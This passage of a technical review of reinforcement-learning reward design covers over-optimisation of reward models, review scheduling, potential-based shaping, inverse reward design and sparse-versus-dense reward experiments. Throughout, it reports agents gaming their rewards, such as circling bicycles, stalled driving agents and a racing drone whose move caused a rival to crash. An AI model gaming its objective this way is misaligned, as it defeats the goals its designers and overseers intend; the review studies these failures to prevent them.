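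Pan and colleagues also looked for early warnings. The reward and the task metric usually had a strong positive correlation, even in environments where agents went on to exploit the reward, so a good correlation early in training is little reassurance. They then tried automatic detectors that measure how much an agent's choices differ from those of a smaller, trusted agent. They tested these on 74 agents, 38 of which one of the researchers had labelled problematic. One detector rated a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89 per cent of the time in a traffic task but only 45 per cent in the pandemic task, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

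Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason to expect more trouble as agents become more capable. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and agents that know their environment perfectly. Under their conditions, an agent that acts at random is useless but safe, because doing serious damage takes skill. A highly capable agent with the same fixed reward tends towards catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The theory supports checking an agent each time its capability increases, but it can't be used to work out where the limit lies for a real agent or how large an increase is safe.

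### Collecting feedback while the agent learns

As an agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged before. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by collecting judgements throughout training. People compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's latest behaviour, and the agent trained on a reward model fitted to their choices.

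To test whether the timing mattered, the researchers also ran a version that collected comparisons only at the beginning, and it did badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and no later comparisons corrected it. The simulated judge in these tests always preferred the clip with the higher score, and it made 700 comparisons per robot task and about 5,500 per video game. New comparisons therefore helped even when the judge never made a mistake, but the tests didn't measure how much real reviewers would add.

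Christiano and colleagues did not spread the comparisons evenly. In the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of them from an untrained agent and then let the rate fall as training went on:

labelling rate ∝ 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

T is the number of training steps so far. The rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. This was meant to produce a good reward model early and still adapt it as the agent reached new situations. In the video games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new judgements would carry enough weight.

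They did not compare this schedule with a constant one. The schedule also seems to conflict with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which reviews become more urgent as the agent nears a good balance. The two are compatible if the agent's behaviour changes much more slowly late in training. A team can check this by measuring how much the behaviour changed between the last two reviews.

Irregular feedback may also cause trouble. In a single run with feedback from real people, the one-legged Hopper robot made uneven progress, which the researchers attribute to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule. They also suspect that uneven labelling in the video games left too many labels on a narrow range of situations.

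### How far one batch of feedback goes

A reward model stays accurate only near the behaviour that people judged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can move before its reward model becomes unreliable. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a large reward model replaced the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of those labels were used to train smaller reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the large one's score as the "true" score. The "true" score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

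They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is 0 if the trained policy gives every answer the same probability as the starting policy did, and grows as the two move apart. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β log d)

The number α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

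Gao and colleagues used the curve to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose people supply fresh labels k times, and the agent covers an equal share of the distance d in each round:

true score after k rounds = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, the formula gives:

| Rounds of feedback | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 |
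| 8 | 5.4 |

Each doubling of the human work adds 1.4 points. The eighth round adds about 0.27 points and the ninth about 0.24, so a team that considers a round worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.25 points should stop after the eighth.

Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The formula also implies that gains grow without limit as rounds are added, which can't be right. Very small rounds may not improve the reward model at all, at least at first, because in their experiments reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

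Collecting one larger batch of comparisons in advance is a poor substitute for repeated rounds, if what Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) applies more widely. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model as the judge. For each reward model, they had a language model write up to 8,192 answers per question and picked the one with the highest predicted reward. The best true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the useful KL divergence also grows with the logarithm, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by at most about 2.3 units. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers already uses about 5.9 units.

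The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm (both explained about 99 per cent of the variation), while growth in proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57 per cent.

The theory covers comparisons that people choose without knowing which answers will matter later. A reviewer who labels the agent's latest answers has that knowledge, so repeated rounds might do better than the logarithm implies. Gao and colleagues left repeated rounds to future work in 2022. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still listed adaptive feedback, human preferences and actual policy training as open questions for their scaling law. REvolve's gains faded in later rounds, but this is only indirect evidence because REvolve rewrote the reward's code instead of retraining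 a reward model.

### Choosing what triggers a review

A team can schedule reviews at fixed intervals or hold them early when certain events occur. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly, so the choice depends mainly on how each can fail.

| Trigger | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time or training steps | Somebody looks even when nothing seems wrong | A faster agent can do more damage between reviews |
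| Amount of optimisation | Tracks how far the agent has moved from behaviour people have checked | The same KL divergence means different things under different training methods |
| Capability gain | Catches jumps like the stopped car | Misses slow drift in an agent that nobody has upgraded |
| Divergence between the reward and a held-out measure | Can reveal over-optimisation while the reward is still rising | The measure may miss the fault, or fall for a good reason |

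One reasonable approach is to set a maximum time between reviews and to review sooner if any of the other triggers occurs. The time limit matters because the other triggers work only if someone has chosen the right thing to watch.

To schedule reviews by the amount of optimisation, a team first needs a trial run. People rate copies of the agent saved at several points in training, and the team finds the point where the ratings stop improving. In later runs, it schedules a review well before that point. The point applies only to the training method used in the trial run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of many answers does, for the same improvement. They also warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot without adding much KL divergence.

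The evidence on capability is mixed. Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. However, they compared only two sizes, and they trained their reward models on data, whereas Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed rewards. A larger agent may be more dangerous mainly where the reward has a loophole that only a capable agent can find. Since nobody knows in advance whether a reward has such a loophole, it is still worth testing the larger agent alongside the smaller one in the same situations before making the switch.

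Tracking average journey time as a held-out measure would have exposed the stopped car at once. But a fall in a held-out measure doesn't always mean something is wrong. In the recommender's first table, diversity falls from 6 to 5 while the total rises from 18.5 to 20, and then from 5 to 1 while the total drops to 16. An alarm on diversity would go off both times, and only someone who knows what users now lack can tell which fall is harmful.

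The harm from a late review depends on where the agent is running. In a simulator, the team restores a saved copy and loses some computing time, but on a real road, people have already been stuck behind the stopped car. If reviewers can't look often enough, the remaining way to meet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is to slow the agent down, for example by letting it control fewer cars or change its policy less often, until the change it can cause between reviews is small enough to be safe again.

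## What added terms change and what missing terms leave out

Frequent reviews and slower agents limit the harm from a bad reward, but designers can prevent some of that harm when they write the reward. They know from theory exactly which terms they can add without changing the best behaviour. The theoretical results on missing terms are more limited. They include a way to infer what the designer probably meant and a proof that very few inexact rewards are completely safe.

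### Why a bonus for progress can reward going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

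Klassen (2016) gives a simple numerical example in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just past the fourth. Each move between positions earns −1, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward between positions. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. Riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Going forward and back 100 times first earns 206, and doing so 1,000 times earns 1,106, so the agent does best by putting off the goal for as long as it can.

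A bonus smaller than 2 would be harmless here, because each detour would lose more reward than it gained. But to choose a safe bonus in a larger world, the designer would have to know how much reward every possible loop loses. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger in robot football, where bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

### A bonus that cancels out

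Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, that estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a more promising state and loses reward by moving back. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that this bonus rewards an improvement in Φ, whereas a direct bonus rewards its current level.

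In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. Every trip from the start to the goal collects a total of 9 in bonuses, however many detours it includes.

To see why this works in general, take a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the bonuses with the usual discounting:

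total bonus = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to the potential of every state between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero as the run goes on, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so the bonus shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The same calculation works from any state, so the bonus also preserves the ranking of actions at every point in a run. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the best one.

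Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy score best in some environment. A designer who wants to use a different bonus therefore needs to know something about the particular environment that makes the bonus safe, as with the bicycle bonus of less than 2.

### What the guarantee leaves to the designer

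The bonus must use the same discount factor as the return, or the terms don't cancel. Without discounting, the proof in Klassen's slides also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state, with no rewards after it.

The potential of the end state also matters. If a crash ends the run and the designer gives it the potential of the place where it happened, a car that crashes just short of its destination keeps nearly all the bonus for getting there. Setting the potential Φ to zero at every end state fixes this. The car then loses its accumulated bonus on the last step whether it crashes or arrives, so only the original reward distinguishes the two outcomes.

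A bonus of this form also preserves any fault in the original reward. If OpenAI had added such a bonus to the CoastRunners score for progress along the course, circling in the lagoon would still have been better than racing. Because the bonus cancels, designers need an ordinary term for anything they care about, such as a passenger's comfort.

The choice of potential doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does affect how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning and similar algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates of future reward. A bad potential therefore gives the agent bad initial estimates. Wiewiora warns that when these estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the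 environment. In environments without randomness, starting with estimates that are too high avoids this.

For simple navigation, distance to the goal makes a good potential. Klassen uses a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A cell eight moves from the goal gets a potential of −8/0.8 = −10, because the agent should need about ten attempts to get there.

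Many tasks have no such measure. The ideal potential is the best return available from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. The same difficulty applies to part of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), where an expert who knows the best policy designs rewards that preserve it, give useful guidance and are simple enough to read.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by using the agent's current estimate of future reward, multiplied by a number η. This sped up learning on a set of 40 Atari games, and an η of about 2 worked best overall. But the paper's proof that learning converges covers positive values of η only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. The settings that helped most are far outside that range, so the support for them is experimental.

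### Inferring what the designer meant

A theorem about preserving the original reward is little help if that reward is incomplete. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where possible. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, and tests it only on maps with those two terrains. The robot then encounters lava. Alice never decided how bad lava is, so the value her reward function assigns to it is accidental. A robot that follows that reward as written may drive into the lava.

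Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected return, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The number β is the designer's assumed skill. At β = 0 the written reward carries no information, and a high β means that the designer almost always picks a reward that works well in training. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction:

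P(intended reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | intended reward) × P(intended reward)

In a small invented example with β = 1, the robot on Alice's test map can reach a target with a reward of 10 in two steps across grass or four steps along dirt, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Under the reward she wrote, it takes the dirt route. She might have meant crossing grass to carry no extra penalty or an extra penalty of 3, and the robot initially gives each possibility a 50 per cent probability.

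| Intended cost of crossing grass | Return across grass | Return along dirt | Chance that Alice writes a reward favouring dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 12% |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 73% |

The last column compares exp(6) for the dirt route with exp(8) or exp(5) for the grass route. Since Alice favoured dirt, the probability that she dislikes grass rises to 73/(73 + 12), or about 86 per cent.

The same calculation provides no information about lava, because no route on the test map crosses any. Each route's return is the same whether the penalty for crossing lava is 0 or 20. If the robot initially assigned a 10 per cent probability to the penalty being 20, it still does after the calculation.

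### Planning for the worst case

Knowing that lava might be harmful helps only if the robot plans accordingly. Suppose a new map offers a two-step shortcut across lava and a five-step route around it. The route around returns 5. The shortcut returns 8 if lava is harmless and −12 if it isn't. With a 90% chance that lava is harmless, the shortcut's average return is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 12 = 6, so a robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut.

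Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible intended rewards and choose the route that does best under the least favourable one:

chosen route = arg max over routes of [ min over sampled rewards of return ]

The worst case is 5 for the route around and −12 for the shortcut, so the robot goes around.

They tested this in a grid world where the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The robot that used inference and worst-case planning entered lava less often than the one that optimised the written reward as given. It also did better in a test of reward hacking, in which two sensors gave matching readings during training, but one then classified a new kind of terrain as the target and the other classified it as grass. The first robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

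In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. Inference still helped when the written reward was a formula fitted directly to those numbers. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

These are small artificial worlds, and no people wrote rewards for them. The researchers drew the written rewards at random in the simpler tests and fixed them in advance in the harder ones. The experiments therefore don't show whether real designers make mistakes the way the formula assumes. P25 in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a reward that failed on some of the layouts it was meant for, and a robot that relied too much on P25's skill would draw the wrong conclusions.

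The method also takes a lot of computation. To work out how likely Alice was to write a particular reward, the computer must compare it with the others she could have written and find the best behaviour for each. My two-route map needed only two comparisons, but a reward with a dozen adjustable weights has infinitely many alternatives.

 

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the comparison with a limited sample. They also tried a shortcut that treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour in training, where a larger β counts as more demonstrations. Both methods still require solving planning problems, which the researchers call a bottleneck.

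A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar avoids lava, but it also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. How cautious it is depends partly on technical choices, such as whether it looks for the worst case once per route or separately at every step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, but it kept the robot out of lava more reliably. The researchers suspect this is because each sampled reward then has to be right about only one kind of terrain at a time. They expect that the robot will make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer a question. Alice would only need to answer one question about lava.

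### Writing one reward per environment

Designers often find that a change which fixes the behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate reward for each environment and leave the computer to combine the results. The combination uses the inference rule from inverse reward design, with one factor for each environment:

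P(intended reward | all written rewards) ∝ P(intended reward) × P(written reward 1 | intended reward) × P(written reward 2 | intended reward) × …

The inference rule treats each reward as evidence only about the things that affected behaviour in the environment the designer wrote it for. Suppose a home robot's first environment contains a glass vase and no people, and its second contains a person and no vase. The first reward's weight on keeping away from people is arbitrary, and averaging the weights would mix it with the meaningful weight from the second reward.

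In the first user study, 30 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk used sliders to set the weights for a navigation task. They did this for five environments, once for each environment separately and once for all five together. Ratner and colleagues measured regret, the intended reward lost compared with the best possible route, on 100 new environments. A further study used a robot arm that had to move around a person and both fragile and sturdy objects. Averaged over the two tasks, designing separately took 51.4 per cent less time than designing for all environments together and led to 69.8 per cent less regret, and participants' ease-of-use ratings were 84.6 per cent higher.

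Participants in the navigation study saw the correct route and adjusted the sliders until the robot followed it. The study therefore tested only how well they could translate a known goal into weights, not how well they could decide what they wanted. Everyone also did the separate version first. Practice should have favoured the joint version, as the researchers point out, although tiredness could have had the opposite effect.

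The gains were smaller in further tests, averaging 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. When every environment contained all of them, the two methods performed about equally well. This method should therefore help a designer most when each chosen environment isolates a few trade-offs.

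### Searching for environments that expose errors

Someone still has to choose the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the computer propose them. The designer writes a reward for a few environments, and the computer uses the same kind of inference to estimate which intended rewards remain plausible. It then looks for the environment where the designer's next revision should be most informative:

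value of an environment = current uncertainty − expected uncertainty after the next revision

Alice would learn nothing about lava from another map of grass and dirt, because the plausible rewards all lead to the same route there. She would learn a lot from a map with a shortcut across lava, because some of the plausible rewards lead across it and others lead around it. The search therefore tends to find cases where the current reward fails, without the designer having to define failure in advance.

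He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The reward was a weighted sum of six features. In tests with simulated designers and with robotics experts, the method found harder scenarios and sped up the design process. The car's behaviour also improved faster in environments not used during design.

The computer keeps the calculation manageable by looking only one revision ahead and by assuming, when it compares environments, that the designer's next answer will be exactly right. The method also needs a simulator or a learned model that can produce a wide range of environments. If none of them contains lava, the search can't propose a map with lava. Worst-case planning is still useful for dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

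The same idea works when people demonstrate a task instead of writing a reward for it. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the computer chooses the environments in which experts demonstrate the task. This reduced the number of demonstrations needed and made the inferred rewards more robust in new environments.

### When a simpler reward can still be hacked

Designers may hope to avoid all this by leaving out only what matters least. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is safe. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With J₁ and J₂ as a policy's expected return under each reward, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, for which

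J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, improving a policy under the written reward can never make it worse under the intended one.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| Intended values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
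| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The missing kitchen never outweighs a difference in the other rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The written reward favours the attic alone over the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms really are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The written reward favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen, which is worth more than both |

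The last two rows have the same written reward, and their intended values differ only in whether the kitchen is worth 2 or 3. A designer who doesn't know which can't tell whether rounding all three values to 1 is safe.

Even the safe rows are unsafe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, for example, one policy might clean only the attic, with a probability of 60 per cent, while another cleans the attic with a probability of 50 per cent and always cleans the kitchen. The written reward gives them 0.6 and 0.5, so it favours the first policy. The intended reward gives them 0.6 and 1.5, so it favours the second.

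Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment of the kind they study, which has finitely many states and actions. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score almost perfectly under the written reward, or only those that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help. The bonus that Ng and colleagues devised meets this condition because it shifts every policy's return equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

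An unhackable alternative to the intended reward always exists for a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, simplification. A simplified reward can turn a preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference or break an existing tie. The third row of the table qualifies. The first doesn't, because the attic and the kitchen are equally valuable under the intended reward but not under the written one. Some rewards have no useful simplification, even when the agent can't act at random.

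### How much the definition demands

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of a hackable reward arguably too strict. A reward is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever produce either policy. The definition also counts cases where an agent misses an unlikely opportunity to do good. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if it gives a low score to a policy that solves climate change, though nobody expects a robot to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. A more practical definition might ignore small differences or weigh each pair by how likely training is to reach it, but the researchers leave that to future work.

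A hackable reward therefore won't necessarily cause trouble, but the proof shows that designers can't rely on the reward alone for safety. The researchers recommend limiting which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises, and checking a trained policy before deployment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about incomplete rewards leads to similar advice, although it depends on assumptions about limited resources that this proof doesn't need.

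The proof also gives designers no reason to prefer rewards with many terms to rewards with few. Any reward, whether it has three terms or fifty, fails the test unless it ranks every policy exactly as the designer intended. Adding a missing term can remove one serious fault and still leave the reward hackable, and it adds a weight that the designer could set wrongly. Only experiments can show which of two inexact rewards does less harm in a new situation.

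## Whether simpler rewards carry over more safely: the experiments

Researchers have compared simple and elaborate rewards many times, mostly on simulated robots, drones and cars. The results are hard to combine because "simple" and "safe" mean different things in different studies.

### What counts as simple, and what counts as safe

A reward function may be simple in that it has few terms, is sparse, scores only the outcome and not the method, or has short code. These properties don't always go together. A reward for passing software tests is sparse and scores only the outcome, but the tests can run to thousands of lines. The number of terms also depends on how the designer writes the function. If the designer splits a collision penalty of 2 into two penalties of 1, the function gains a term but every reward stays the same.

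Safety can mean that an agent keeps succeeding when conditions change, that it succeeds in the way the designer intended, or that it doesn't damage people or property. A racing drone that wins by forcing its rivals into the gates succeeds but causes harm.

It also matters whether a team moves a trained agent, for example from a simulator to a real robot, or reuses a reward function to train a new agent somewhere else. Many of the experiments below test neither, because the agents are trained and tested in the same conditions.

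### Sparse rewards for reaching a target

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rewards for a simulated two-jointed arm that must move its fingertip to a target:

- Guiding: minus the distance to the target, or +1 for each step inside it
- Contact: +1 for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise
- Minimum-time: −1 for each step until the fingertip arrives almost at rest

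The researchers trained 30 agents with each reward. Agents trained on the guiding reward learned fastest, while the minimum-time agents learned slowest and most unevenly. But after training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard version, which has a smaller target. On the hard version, they also earned more of the guiding reward than the agents trained on it.

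Sparseness alone can't explain this. The contact reward is sparse too, yet its agents did worse than the minimum-time agents even by the contact reward's own measure. The episode rules also differed. Contact and guiding runs always lasted 1,000 steps, while a minimum-time run ended only on arrival. If the arm ran out of time, the researchers moved it to a new starting position, kept the target where it was and charged the agent for the reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a charge of 20, an arm that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of

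3 × (−100 − 20) − 25 = −385

The new starting positions can help an arm that is stuck. Having to arrive almost at rest may also explain why these agents stayed inside the target longer.

The minimum-time reward works only if an untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues treated reaching the goal ten times in the first 20,000 steps as enough, and adjusted the time limit to achieve this. With this rule, four real robots learned tasks from camera images within two to three hours each. All of that training took place on the physical robots, so the experiments did not test transfer from a simulator.

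*Trajectory Planning of Robotic Manipulator in Dynamic Environment Exploiting DRL* (2024) also reports better results for a robot arm with a sparse reward than with a dense one, 94.3 versus 36.0 in one case and 71.8 versus 16.5 in another. In the second case, training with the dense reward had not converged after 500 epochs, so the gap may partly reflect how long the agents trained.

### Drones that had to fly away from the gate

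Drone racing experiments show more clearly when a dense reward hinders learning. A racing drone is usually rewarded for progress, meaning how much closer it has moved to the next gate since the last step. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compares this with a sparser reward. A drone gets 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one behind its rival and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and sharp turning commands.

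They first trained drones to fly alone on two tracks, with and without obstacles, and gave each trained drone 50 attempts at three laps:

| Track | Progress reward: success | Progress reward: lap time | Sparse reward: success | Sparse reward: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight, clear | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure of eight, obstacles | 0% | – | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex, clear | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
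| Complex, obstacles | 0% | – | 0% | 10.08 s |

The progress reward produced faster drones on both clear tracks. With obstacles, a drone had to fly away from the next gate before reaching it, and the progress reward penalises every such step. These penalties cancel out by the time the drone reaches the gate, much like the bonuses of Ng and colleagues, so the detour was not a bad choice overall. But the penalties probably kept the learning algorithm from discovering the detour. Pasumarti and colleagues likewise say that the reward restricts exploration.

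On the complex track with obstacles, the sparse reward also failed, although the drone finished a few laps. Training two drones against each other with the sparse reward solved that problem. In simulated races across all the tracks, the resulting policy won 91 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers then moved the policies to real drones. Drones trained against a rival using the sparse reward had an average speed that differed from their speed in simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for drones trained alone using the progress reward. The drones trained against a rival also crashed less. But this comparison changes both the reward and the number of drones in training, and it uses three races per track. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that competition helped because a rival adds variety to the training conditions, an explanation that doesn't depend on the reward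 being sparse.

The researchers had trained another pair of drones with progress and overtaking rewards, and these flew erratically on real hardware. The sparse-reward drone crashed in all three real races against one of them, twice while it had a clear lead.

Rewarding drones for winning also encouraged tactics that would be unacceptable outside a race. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide going into a gate and its rival hit the frame. The crash penalty applied only to the drone that crashed, so nothing in the reward discouraged the leader from making its rival crash.

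### A "single" driving reward with eleven penalties

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared a simpler reward for simulated driving with the one used by Roach, a popular system. Roach's reward adds terms for matching a desired speed, position and direction, all calculated by hand-written rules. Early in training, agents using the Roach reward sometimes waited at green lights. A car standing at a red light earns the full speed reward, so an agent could stay through the green light and collect that reward again when the light turned red.

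The CaRL reward, mentioned earlier as an alternative to a weighted sum, scores route completion:

reward = progress this step × penalty factors − final penalty

Suppose a car covers 0.2 per cent of its route in one step while driving 4 km/h over the limit and dangerously close to another car. Each fault halves the reward, so the step earns 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1. The whole route earns at most 100, so no loophole can earn unlimited reward.

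In what Jaeger and colleagues call a single reward, six kinds of fault end a run and five others reduce the progress reward. One of those five, discomfort, covers six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. The reward is simple in that it mostly scores an outcome, but it is neither short nor sparse.

They trained agents on both rewards with PPO and varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps that the algorithm averages for each update. The driving score combines route completion with deductions for violations:

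| Mini-batch size | Roach reward | CaRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

A team that used only the standard size of 256 would have concluded that the elaborate reward was better. At 1,024, the Roach agents got stuck, and on many routes they stood still to collect the position and direction rewards. This is strong evidence that the best reward depends on the training settings, as Booth and colleagues also found in Hungry Thirsty.

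The finished CaRL agent scored 64 and the original Roach scored 22, but most of that gap does not come directly from the reward. Better training settings alone raised Roach to 34. Swapping the reward and enlarging the mini-batch raised it to 38, a small gain compared with the variation between training runs. The rest came after training on 30 times more data, changing the network, and widening the view of the road. The simpler reward helped indirectly by allowing the large mini-batches needed to train efficiently on that much data.

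Jaeger and colleagues also reused their reward in a second simulator, nuPlan, where it needed one extra term. Runs in nuPlan always last 15 seconds, so the reward no longer discouraged crashes once a car had finished its route early, and agents drove aggressively. They fixed this with a bonus for every step without a run-ending fault.

A more elaborate version then scored higher in nuPlan. The researchers replaced some of the multiplied penalties with added terms, weighted to match the benchmark's own formula, and the score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in traffic that doesn't react to the car, though that agent also had twice as much training data. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the original simulator, the same reward made driving worse because agents again learned to stand still. Each nuPlan run starts with the car already moving, which makes it easier for agents to get out of that behavior. The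 tuned reward therefore worked well in one simulator and carried over badly to the other, while the plainer one worked in both after a repair. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that simple rewards are safer to reuse, but it covers only two simulators, and the CARLA tests were preliminary. Nobody tested the agents in unfamiliar towns or on a real car.

### Walking robots with fewer than ten terms

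Reward functions for walking robots have traditionally been long. The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning often needs extensive reward shaping to produce walking at all, and that even the usual objective, matching a commanded speed, can be too restrictive for movements such as jumping over a gap. It lists sparser rewards for reaching a position as one promising alternative.

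*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than ten reward terms, where more than 20 are common. Some reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet and not falling. Others penalise extreme joint positions, crossed or splayed feet, a tilted torso and jerky commands. The researchers trained the policies in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, with rough ground and random pushes, then ran them on two models of humanoid robot.

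Nearly the same reward worked on both robots and with three training algorithms, which is some evidence against reward overfitting. But Seo and colleagues compared algorithms, not long and short rewards. One of the three algorithms, PPO, also performed poorly when the pushes came every one to three seconds. They report performance as speed tracking, which doesn't show how often a robot fell or what it hit.

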